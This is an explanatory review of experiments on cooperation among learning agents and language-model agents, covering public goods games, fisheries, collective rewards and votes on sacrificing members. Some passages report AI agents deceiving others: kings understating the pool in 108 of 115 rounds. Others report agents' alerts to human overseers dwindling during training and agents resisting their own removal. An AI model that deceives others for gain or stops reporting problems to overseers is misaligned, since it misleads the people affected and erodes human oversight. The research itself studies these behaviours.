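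Suppose both penalties are 0.8 per token in the four-player game. If the other three contribute everything, a player who keeps her tokens gets 44 but is 20 ahead of each of them. The penalty of 16 reduces her 44 to 28, so she prefers to contribute and get 32. But if one of the others free rides, contributing is worth 18.7 to her and keeping her tokens is worth 25.3, so she keeps them. Inequity aversion, as economists call this dislike, turns the game into a stag hunt. Free riders can't exploit her for long, but she contributes only if she expects everyone else to.

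In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave agents that learn by trial and error an aversion to inequity, with one penalty for being ahead of others and another for being behind. The agents compared running totals of recent rewards, because a single reward in a long game is little evidence of who is doing well. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) explain in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that the two penalties have different effects. In a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, an agent that dislikes being ahead has a reason to share the cleaning. In an orchard that agents can strip bare, an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to punish greedy agents, which it can do by firing a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from itself.

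Both dislikes can also reduce the group's total earnings, since an agent can reduce inequality by earning less or by making others poorer. When Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse agents in the orchard, the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group's average total was −1,935.

### Altruism and fairness together

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the other agent's rewards with concern for equality. For the river game with two agents, they chose an objective that amounts to

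(0.3 × own^0.2 + 0.7 × other^0.2)^5

where "own" and "other" are the rewards that each agent can expect from then on. Suppose the two agents will earn 20 between them. The formula values an even split at 10, giving everything to the other agent at about 3.4, and keeping everything at about 0.05. A plain weighted sum, 0.3 × own + 0.7 × other, would value the same three results at 10, 14 and 6. An agent with that objective would rather have nothing than share equally, and the fairness part of the formula prevents this.

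The table shows in how many of ten training runs both agents learned to clean. In the harder version, the cleaning tool failed half the time.

| What the agent's objective included | Both clean, harder version | Both clean, normal version | Joint reward per step, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| The average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
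| Its own reward and inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.31 |

With selfish or averaged rewards, one agent cleaned and the other gathered apples in every run. Wei and colleagues also found that a greater weight on the other agent's rewards led to more cleaning, while a stronger preference for fairness divided the cleaning and the apples more evenly but added little to the total work. When the weight on an agent's own rewards became very small, equality collapsed.

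These are small experiments, and the researchers tuned the weights for each game. Their agents also tended not to punish free riders, and both agents in each pair had the same objective. The results are therefore weak evidence of how such an agent would fare with a selfish partner.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Wei and colleagues' agents could see each other's rewards as numbers, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. A self-driving car, for example, can detect that another maker's car is waiting at a junction, but not how heavily that car's software penalizes the delay.

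Mohamed and colleagues have each agent estimate another agent's unknown reward from its own experience. The agent first learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same prediction to what the other agent sees and does, and uses the estimate in place of the real reward. For instance, an agent that has gained 10 by walking through an open door will count another agent's exit as worth 10.

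One test of whether agents can be built to care about the group used a game in which five agents are in a locked room. The door opens only if at least three agents pull a lever at once. Each puller loses 1 point and each agent at the door gains 10, so the best possible total is 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. Selfish agents never learned to pull and earned nothing. Agents that cared about the others' estimated rewards reached 17, as did agents that saw the real rewards.

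But the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Each lost a point that it would have kept if nobody had acted, and was never compensated. When the researchers gave the agents a record of who had gained in the past, different agents began to pull the lever. The total then fell to about a quarter of the best possible, because the agents had no way to tell whose turn it was.

The river game, with five agents, had the same problem on a larger scale. Agents that wanted the others to do well and could see the real rewards produced the most apples, 1,530 per episode. Among them, the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing, while the richest ate a third of the apples. Inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards produced about 12 per cent less in total, but each ate about a fifth of the apples, did about a fifth of the cleaning and earned about 270.

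The estimates helped the inequity-averse agents, probably because the researchers added each agent's expected future rewards to them. An agent that has just eaten an apple looks richer than one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow near the cleaner. With real rewards and a strong dislike of being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether. When expected rewards were included, the cleaner no longer looked like the poorest member of the group.

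That advantage disappeared when agents could see only the part of the map around them. The forecasts then became misleading. Cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed, while agents with simple benevolence kept cooperating. The method also assumes that others value things in much the same way. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, no version gave them a larger share of the apples.

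### One reward for everyone

A simpler way to make agents care about the group is to give every agent the same training reward, computed from the group's result. This collective reward creates the same incentives as a prosocial weight of 1, so all four players in the public goods game would contribute.

The weakness of a shared reward is that an idle agent gets as much as a busy one. Working out which agents earned the reward is called the credit-assignment problem. Suppose nine agents each make a choice that randomly adds 1 to the group's result or takes 1 away. An agent's own choice accounts for only a ninth of the variation in its reward. If it idles while the others do well, training will reinforce the idling. Over enough attempts, idling should slightly lower the agent's average reward, but the agent may settle into bad habits before it learns this.

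Averaged rewards may have failed for this reason in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. In the harder version of the river game, pairs in which both agents cleaned usually did better, so the agent that didn't clean could have earned more by helping, but it never learned to. One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference between the group's result and an estimate of what the group would have achieved without it. This difference reward gives a clearer signal, but it requires a believable estimate of something that didn't happen.

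### A company made of copies

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by General Reasoning to train language-model agents on a collective reward without working out which agents deserved the credit. The developer started from an open model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One copy of the model acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others as specialists. The copies differed only in their instructions and memories. They shared files and a message board, and could read one another's reasoning.

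The group attempted each task many times, usually in batches of 16. Training made everything the agents had written in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above its batch's average, and less likely if it scored below. A specialist that had done nothing useful in a successful attempt was therefore reinforced as much as the one that had solved the problem. The researchers relied on large numbers of attempts, across 147 kinds of task, to average out these errors. They also set time limits, so that dividing up the work could help, and added small penalties for faulty commands and for using fewer specialists than allowed.

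The method raised the group's average score from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent on 16 tests that the researchers had kept out of training. With eight specialists, the trained model scored 39.0 per cent on difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 per cent alone. On coding tests, however, the group did no better than a single agent. A single agent that could write as much as the whole group also achieved about four-fifths of the overall gain, though it took about three times as long.

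The agents also became more helpful to one another. Early in training, a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague in about 10 per cent of team attempts; by the end, the figure was nearly 60 per cent. The share of groups in which an agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent.

### What carried over to other games

Zarov and colleagues then examined whether agents trained this way would cooperate in situations they had not trained on. They saved copies of the model at ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200, and tested each one in social dilemmas. The table shows the main results.

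| | Early in training | In between | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods contributions, no punishment | 49% | 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 | 51% |
| Public goods contributions, with punishment | 94–97% | 94–97% | 94–97% |
| Choices of stag in the stag hunt | 98% | Steady fall | 56% |
| Tokens spent against a rival team | 56% | About 2% at steps 150–165 | 10–12% |

Without punishment, agents from every checkpoint began the game generously. From step 150 onwards, contributions usually fell as the game went on, and in 71 per cent of games nobody gave anything in the final round, compared with 23 per cent at step 100. The pattern is similar to the one in Zurich. But contributions at the last checkpoint were no different from those at step 50, so this game doesn't show that the training as a whole made the agents less generous.

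The fall is clearer in the stag hunt. In each of three rounds, eight agents chose between a hare, which guaranteed 4 tokens, and a stag, which they could catch only if at least six of them chose it. Groups caught the stag in almost every round at first, but in only about half of the rounds by the end of training. The agents' reasoning grew longer, and nearly all of them eventually mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff, up from 84 per cent at step 50. They didn't talk more about their own interests.

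When other agents are this cautious, an agent can have good reason to be cautious too. If each of the other seven agents independently has a 56 per cent chance of choosing the stag, there is about a 34 per cent chance that at least five of them will. An agent should then take the hare unless its share of the stag is worth about three times as much. At the earlier rate of 98 per cent, the hunt would almost certainly have succeeded.

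Collective reward may do little to prepare agents for this kind of doubt. During training, all the agents received the same reward, so none had anything to gain by letting the group down. In the games, each agent had its own payoff and had to guess what the others would do.

Two more games gave mixed results. In one, the agents that spent less on attacking a rival team mostly kept the tokens or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1 per cent into a pool that would have helped both teams. In the other, a fishery, agents were told the sustainable catch. They asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times that amount at every checkpoint, and the stock never collapsed. Knowing the sustainable catch probably removed much of the uncertainty that caused them difficulty in the stag hunt.

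### Two of eight must leave

The hardest test put eight agents in an underwater crew with too little air to last until rescue. Six could survive if the other two left in time, but those two would almost certainly die. No payment or later favour could compensate them for leaving.

In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left and the air never ran out. Early on, too many left. At step 50, an average of 0.73 agents per run died unnecessarily, and from step 150 onwards the average was between 0.03 and 0.30. The average number of survivors rose from 5.23 to a peak of 5.60 at steps 186 to 190, close to the best possible result of six. The crews often drew lots to decide who should leave. Of the agents picked by lot, 61 per cent complied at step 50, 77 per cent at step 170 and 68 per cent at step 200, though the difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

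In two of the 30 runs at step 200, the crews drew lots, but most of the agents picked did not leave and nobody took their place. The air ran out on the seventh day with six or seven agents still aboard, and average survival across all 30 runs fell to 5.10. In one of these two runs, an agent called Dale was willing to leave "if the group thinks I should". The others left the decision to the agents who had been picked, so everyone waited for somebody else to go.

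The crew's lottery had no penalty for refusing, unlike a military draft or a jury summons. Two failures are too few to show that the last stage of training made agents less willing to sacrifice themselves, especially since most crews still made the sacrifice. The failures show, though, that agents can accept the need for a sacrifice and still not settle who will make it, as happened when the agents with the lever tried to take turns.

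### Loyalty and its causes

Zarov and colleagues also ran three scenarios in which agents could report a problem to people outside the group. These drew on the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated among themselves and none alerted a human. The agents in these scenarios almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves. But in two scenarios, their reports to human overseers became rare during training and stayed rare. In the third, reports fell and then recovered.

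The researchers suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause of this decline or of the changes in the games. The model also trained under time limits and a company structure, after first learning from another model's examples, and any of these could have affected its behavior. The ten checkpoints come from a single training run, so some of the rises and falls may not appear in another. To separate the effects of the collective reward from those of training in general, the researchers would have needed to train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing, which they could not afford.

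## What do language-model agents do when the group's interest costs them?

The company of copies had trained on a shared reward before anyone tested it in a social dilemma. Most language models have had no such training, but researchers have tested many of them in contribution and harvesting games. The results depend heavily on how the game is designed and what goals the agents are given.

### Emptying the lake

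The best-known early test is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In its fishing version, five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents catch 50 tons, or 10 each, the lake refills, but if they catch 80, the 20 tons left grow only to 40. The fishery collapses when fewer than 5 tons remain.

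Only a small fraction of the models sustained the shared resource (fish, pasture or clean water) for all 12 months. Even the best model did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, attributes most of the failures to an inability to reason about the long-term effects of a catch.

GPT-4o, one of the now old models that Piatti and colleagues tested, was also used in several later experiments, and its results depended heavily on the set-up. In Borah's own game, four GPT-4o agents with equal rights shared a pool of $120 that doubled after each round, and the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) put groups of eight GPT-4o agents into an extended version of GovSim. Without a leader, none of the groups sustained the stock for six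 rounds.

Borah's game was much easier than the extended GovSim. No agent could take more than $30 a round, and agents earned money from what they left in the pool as well as from what they took. Taking another $3 earned an agent $1 but cut its share of the remainder by 75 cents, so it gained only 25 cents. The agents in the extended GovSim had no such protection, and their stock grew back at a random rate.

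Larger groups did even worse. Faulkner and colleagues tested groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents without a leader, and in every run the agents took the entire stock in the first round. With a stock of 100 units, 20 agents can sustainably take about 2.5 units each, so a catch of 5 units each, which looks modest, empties the fishery.

### Rewards where people used penalties

Agents in GovSim could talk but could not fine one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let models choose between a community with rewards and penalties and one without, as Gürerk and his co-authors had done with people. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, and the instructions did not tell them what to aim for. Each would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if none contributed.

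The first four models in the table answer directly. The other five are reasoning models, which their developer trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| | Average contribution out of 20 | Share of choices for the community with sanctions | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
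| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Like people, the most cooperative models ended up in the community with sanctions, but they used the sanctions differently. People handed out 1.66 penalties for every reward. No model handed out more than 0.88, and GPT-4o never punished anyone. A reward in this game leaves the group's total unchanged, because the recipient gains the token that the giver spends, whereas each token spent on a penalty reduces that total by four. This probably explains why GPT-4o earned more than Llama despite contributing less. But each group contained copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards alone would work against a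 determined free rider.

Newer models have superseded all of these. Several of the 2026 studies still used some of them, and the newer models they added were often the small, cheap versions that companies sell alongside their best systems.

### Managers, leaders and kings

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had five agents play a public goods game, to which they added messages, managers and elections. They told each agent to maximise its own earnings. Without communication or a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed 12 of its 20 tokens on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o about 10, DeepSeek V3 8.4, Grok 3 1.5 and Qwen Plus nothing. The researchers counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude's 100 per cent cooperation rate means it always gave something, usually about half its tokens.

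Seyedin and colleagues report an experiment in which a manager could see what each agent had contributed and spend tokens to fine or reward the others. With a manager, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16 to 100 per cent, and Qwen's from zero to between 56 and 76 per cent. However, the groups with managers could also send messages, and the comparison groups could not. In a separate experiment, messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent, so most of the improvement may have come from communication.

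The effect of communication also depended on whether messages were public or private. Public messages doubled Claude's contributions to the full 20 tokens. When agents could send only private messages, Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 31.5 per cent, from 55.5 per cent with no communication. The 55.5 per cent figure is a reason for caution, because Gemini's rate was 96 per cent under the same conditions in the first experiment. Each experiment had five trials per condition, and the paper gives no measure of the variation between trials.

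Groups seldom voted out their manager. Groups made up of one model never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 out of 48. Most of these groups cooperated almost completely, so voters may have had little reason to replace the manager. But paying the manager a salary of five tokens a round changed how agents campaigned. Only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, such as rewards in return for votes, when the manager was unpaid, but every model except GPT-4o did so when there was a salary.

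Faulkner and colleagues found a larger benefit from elections in their version of GovSim. Candidates proposed a fishing policy before each round, the other agents voted, and the group used the winner's policy to guide its catch. Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long.

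The researchers had given the candidates personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, and voters mostly chose those who cared about the group. Elections may be only part of the reason these groups did better than the leaderless ones. In the groups of eight, four agents were candidates, and they kept fishing whether or not they won. An altruist who takes three or four units a round helps preserve the stock even after losing every election, and the leaderless groups had no such agents.

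Groups also did better under a good appointed leader than under elected ones. Groups of GPT-4o agents told to be honest caught 179 units on average under elected leaders, 221 under a permanent leader who cared about both the group and itself, and 101 under a permanent competitive leader. Voting seems most useful as protection against a permanent competitive leader.

In three of Borah's four versions of the game, one agent chose after seeing what the other three had taken. This agent was either a "boss", who could take no more than anyone else, or a "king", who could take everything left. In the last version, the king also told the others how much was in the pool before they chose, and could lie. The table covers six of the eleven models and shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, based on five runs per figure.

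| | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kings who reported the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of the models understated it, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king.

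People don't handle this power well either. In the laboratory experiment on which Borah based the game, human kings took an average of $18.16, while GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. But the people played only once and had no future income to protect, whereas the models had eleven rounds left, so GPT-4o's similar figure is not evidence of much restraint.

### Worse than selfish

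Before the last round, a selfish king who thought ahead would not empty the pool, because he would earn more by holding back. Suppose the other three take $15 each and leave $75. If the king takes it all, he earns $25 and the game ends. If he takes $15, he earns $5 from that and $15 as his quarter of the $60 that remains, for a total of $20. The pool then refills to $120, and he can earn $20 again in the next round.

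In a separate question, Borah asked the six models in the table to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that paid more over several rounds. Each model answered correctly at least 92 per cent of the time. Yet when GPT-4o-mini played a king who did not report the pool, it lost the pool in the first round of all five runs.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of self-defeating behaviour among equals. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 managed household electricity over 24 rounds. Each household was 2.75 kilowatt-hours short every night after using its own daytime surplus, and could draw on a shared reserve, buy from the grid or switch something off. The reserve refilled fastest when half full. The researchers told each agent to protect its own supply and warned that heavy use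 could reduce what the group could draw later.

When the reserve could regain at least the 11 kilowatt-hours that the four households needed in total, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. When it could regain only 9.17 kilowatt-hours, it was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The households could have made up the difference by each saving less than half a kilowatt-hour a night, out of a demand of 10. Instead, they kept up their supply in the first half of the run and bought most of their grid electricity in the second.

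The researchers also calculated that purely selfish households would have preserved the reserve if each valued the next round at 95 per cent of the present one. At 90 per cent, they would have drained it much as the models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient agents, though poor planning or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same result. They also saw only the reserve's current state, with no history of what anyone had drawn, which must have made the decline harder to notice.

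These failures need a different remedy from free riding. An agent that loses by its own standards may need a better forecast or a reminder of what happens in later rounds, whereas a free rider in a public goods game gets the outcome it prefers.

### Groups of 64

Asking a model for every decision becomes expensive when there are hundreds of agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in plain language and turn them into short programs. Half the instructions were for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. They collected 9,216 programs and ran them in groups of up to 256.

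They also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of whoever was earning more. The table shows where these populations settled in three games: a public goods game, a game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a shared-resource game. A welfare score of 0 per cent is the worst possible total and 100 per cent is the best.

| | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 4 | Users with group-minded agents, groups of 64 |
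|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

A group of four sometimes happens to consist entirely of group-minded agents, who then earn more than the members of other groups, and other agents imitate them. This almost never happens in a group of 64.

Olson's problem, that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows, explains part of the contrast in the public goods game. The multiplier was 2 for every group size, so a contributor got back half of each token in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. The agents were also anonymous and could not communicate, so they could not use most of the devices that help large human groups cooperate.

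The models differed a good deal before any copying began. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs still cooperated enough to do well, while GPT's came close to the worst possible result. But in the resource game, groups of 64 made up only of Gemini's group-minded programs reached just half of the possible welfare. Instructing a model to serve the group is therefore not much use if the resulting strategy doesn't work at the group's size.

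### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning often leads models to strategies that are rational for the individual but harmful to the group. The models' explanations fit this conclusion. In the community without sanctions, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Models whose cooperation grew were 63 percentage points more likely to give cooperative arguments than the model whose cooperation collapsed.

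But all their reasoning models came from OpenAI, and these also differed from the other models in ways besides reasoning. In a fairer test, the researchers varied the amount of reasoning within one model, o3-mini. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6, although the last figure comes from a single run. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected almost always when there was no mechanism, whether or not it reasoned step by step. In the energy experiment, high reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the reserve's best level from 46 to 10 per cent, but made no reliable difference to GPT or Grok.

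Models that don't reason at length can be just as destructive. Llama-3.3-70B was the most generous model in the experiment with sanctions, but as a king it took $60 in the first round and lost the pool in the second. Of the six kings in the table, o3, a reasoning model, took the least in the first round, $12.60.

Researchers disagree about which models count as reasoning models. Faulkner and colleagues list GPT-4o as one, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use it as an example of a non-reasoning model. Borah puts GPT-5 among the non-reasoning models, although it can reason before it answers.

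The evidence that reasoning makes models selfish in general is therefore weak. Reasoning probably helps an agent find whatever serves its goal. That may mean keeping its tokens if the goal is to earn them in a public goods game, or using less electricity today if the goal is to have some next week.

### Playing to win

An agent's behaviour also depends on the goal it is given. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, GPT's programs cooperated 67 per cent of the time when GPT was told to care about the group and 9 per cent when it was told to be selfish. Other details of the prompt mattered much less. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models and got nearly the same results. Seyedin and colleagues told agents that the other players were people, AI systems or a mixture, and saw almost no change in five of the six models.

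When researchers tell a model to maximise its own points and it free rides, it shows that it understands the game and can follow instructions, but researchers learn little about its disposition, meaning what it would do without an assigned goal. Qwen contributed nothing when instructed to maximise its earnings, which is the textbook answer for a selfish player. Claude contributed an average of exactly 10 tokens under the same instruction, which is harder to interpret. It could reflect generosity, an expectation that others would reciprocate, or just a habit of picking the middle number.

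Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not give the models a goal, which comes closer to testing how they are disposed to act. But a page of rules about tokens and payoffs still suggests that the aim is to earn them. The models' training data also probably includes many accounts of the original experiments, so a model that recognises the game may imitate the behaviour described in them.

The tokens also buy nothing, so giving them away is a loss only because the agent's instructions or the scoring define it as one. A game can still show whether an agent follows a rule or plans ahead, but it is poor evidence of what the agent would do if a user's money or a company's contract were at stake.

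Finally, agents in these games learn from the rules that the resource is shared, who shares it and usually how fast it recovers. They would rarely get this information elsewhere. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers competing to collect training data for language models, which nobody had given such a description, have accidentally knocked small code-hosting sites offline by sending too much traffic. An agent in that position would have to notice that it was using a shared resource before it could decide how much to take.

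## Will an agent accept a loss that nobody repays?

In most of the games researchers have given language models, an agent that held back would have recovered its loss if the others had held back too. The game about an underwater crew that had to lose two of its eight members was an exception, because nobody could repay the two who left.

Most of the devices described so far fail with an agent in that position. Repetition works only when there may be another round, and an agent that will be gone won't have one. Nor can it benefit from a good reputation or a payment that arrives too late. A penalty does little to deter an agent when obeying already means losing everything. A payment may still help if it goes to someone the agent cares about, such as a conscript's family. Otherwise the group must use force or rely on the agent's concern for the others.

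A hypothetical fishery shows the incentives. A lake holds 56 units of fish, and whatever the agents leave each round doubles, up to 56. Each agent needs 7 units a round or it starves. Four agents take 28, and the 28 they leave grow back to 56, so they can continue indefinitely. Five agents take 35, and the remaining 21 grow to 42. The second round leaves only 7, which grow to 14, enough to feed two agents in the third. An agent that leaves at the start therefore gives up about two rounds of life and saves the other four. All five should welcome a fair draw to decide who leaves, since each would have a four in five chance of surviving. But the agent that loses the draw does better by staying for those two rounds, and better still if another agent leaves instead.

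### Five agents and their laws

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built this problem into a version of GovSim called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five copies of a model fish for up to 12 rounds. After each catch they talk, and any of them may propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move savings between the agents and a shared treasury, or remove a member. Software tests each law on a copy of the game and sends faulty ones back for repair. The agents then read a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs again in every later round.

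Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and two sizes each of Qwen 3.5 and Mistral, with five runs per model in each condition. The lake always started with room for 100 units. It stayed that size in one version, shrank to 65 in another, and shrank to 56 in the harshest. At 65, there was enough for five agents only if they saved some of the early surplus.

The table shows how many runs reached the last round without anyone starving. Rehm calls this intact survival. But a member the others have voted out does not count as starved, so a group that expels four of its five members can still qualify as intact.

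| | No laws | Agents make laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough, with saving | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-rule seems to help when fish are plentiful, but the improvement is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. The effect also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. In the harshest version, self-rule produced one success in 40 runs.

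### Drafted, then voted down

In the harshest version, the agents proposed 118 laws that would have removed particular members at once, but passed only two. Ninety-one of the proposals would have removed at least two members together, which is more than the lake example suggests was necessary. The agents due to leave voted for such laws 6 per cent of the time. Those who would have stayed did so only 18 per cent of the time, although they had the most to gain, so self-interest cannot fully explain the lack of support.

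Self-interest is easier to see in how authors treated their own laws. Nearly all the removal laws gave a condition instead of a name, so an author might learn only from the trial run whom the law would catch. When it caught only others, authors voted for their own law 66 per cent of the time. When it caught them, they did so 19 per cent of the time. (These figures leave out the runs with extended reasoning, where the gap was just as wide.)

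The one successful run belonged to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents whose lake was badly depleted. They voted 3–2 for a law that removed four of them, including the agent that proposed it, and all three votes in favour came from agents it removed. The proposer described the law as a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there from the start, so the order in which the program listed them presumably decided who stayed. The remaining agent reached the final round.

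Rehm then varied the harshest version in three ways. Letting the models reason at length before proposing and voting raised the number of successes from 1 in 40 to 11, and all 11 of those groups removed members. Letting a single agent pass laws without a vote produced six successes, an improvement that could be due to chance, so removing the vote was evidently not enough to ensure success. That agent approved every removal law it wrote, but it passed slightly fewer laws per run than the voting groups did.

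The other change was a treasury that started with 100 units. In a lake of 56, five agents fall short by 7 units a round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury could cover the shortfall if the agents passed a law to share it out. Groups again succeeded 11 times, but in ten of those runs the treasury made a sacrifice unnecessary and all five members survived. Proposals to remove someone fell from 147 to 49. But all 11 successes came from three of the eight models. The other five failed in every run, because the treasury paid out nothing without a law and could not protect the lake from overfishing.

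### A name on the ballot

Groups passed removal laws more often when the trial run removed nobody and the ballot named nobody. This happened, for example, when a law required members to leave if the stock fell below a certain level and the stock was still above it. But the groups and the laws also differed in other ways, which may explain why these laws passed more often.

To isolate the cause, Rehm had all eight models vote on edited versions of a law that one group had passed. When fish are scarce, the law caps everyone's catch and removes any agent that cannot get enough to live on. Rehm changed one number so that some versions immediately removed a member named on the ballot, while others named nobody and would remove a member only in a future crisis. The models approved the immediate removal on 8 per cent of ballots and the deferred one on 55 per cent.

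That comparison changes the timing and the naming together, so Rehm ran a follow-up that separated their effects. The table shows how often the models approved each version.

| | A peer would go | The voter would go |
|---|---|---|
| Now, no name on the ballot | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Now, named | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| In a later crisis, no name on the ballot | 56.1% | 53.8% |
| In a later crisis, named | 50.6% | 15.3% |

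Timing made the larger difference. Approval fell sharply when the ballot named the voter. It changed little on average when the ballot named a peer, though individual models moved in opposite directions. When the ballot named nobody, agents were almost as willing to pass a law that would apply to them as one that would apply to somebody else, even though a careful reader could have worked out from the catch figures who was at risk.

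Most of the voters had noticed the removal, since two-thirds mentioned it when explaining their vote on the deferred version. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full program, 80 per cent mentioned it, and they still approved the deferred removal more often than the immediate one, by 35 per cent to 4.

Agreeing to a deferred removal is also a smaller commitment, because the removal may never happen. Agents passed 66 such laws across all the games, but the group went on to remove someone in only 24 cases. The replayed law would also have acted very late, when the stock had fallen to 10, enough to feed one agent for one round. So the 55 per cent does not show that agents will accept a sacrifice early enough to help. In the full games, all seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of six that waited until the middle of the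 game or later. However, the groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

Unlike a military draft, a deferred removal needed no fines or prison to make those who lost by it comply. The removal took effect automatically by law, so an agent that had voted for it could not back out on its own.

### Consent to one's own removal

In another set of ballots, Rehm asked the models to vote on a law that would immediately remove one named agent. Half the ballots named the voter. The described state of the lake also varied, and in the harshest case four agents could survive but five could not. Some ballots opened with a short note. The table shows how often the models approved the removal in six of the twelve versions.

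| Note at the top of the ballot | Removing a peer, all lakes | Removing oneself, all lakes | Removing oneself, too little fish for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Duty, and the removed agent will die | 50.4% | 31.7% | 73.8% |
| Put your own survival first | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will die | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
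| Removal requires a proven offence and a prior warning | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

When there was too little fish for five agents, the rate at which agents consented to their own removal ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on the note they were given. Rehm describes the change as a single sentence of framing, but the notes are short paragraphs that also tell the agent what to value. The duty note calls cooperation a virtue, including a willingness to pass laws that make a fellow agent leave, and promises that the community's survival will reward those who sacrifice themselves. The opposite note tells the agent to put its own survival above any claim about the greater good. A model that votes accordingly is following instructions, so the range reflects obedience as much as selflessness. Rehm accepts that the duty note gives an upper bound on what framing can do.

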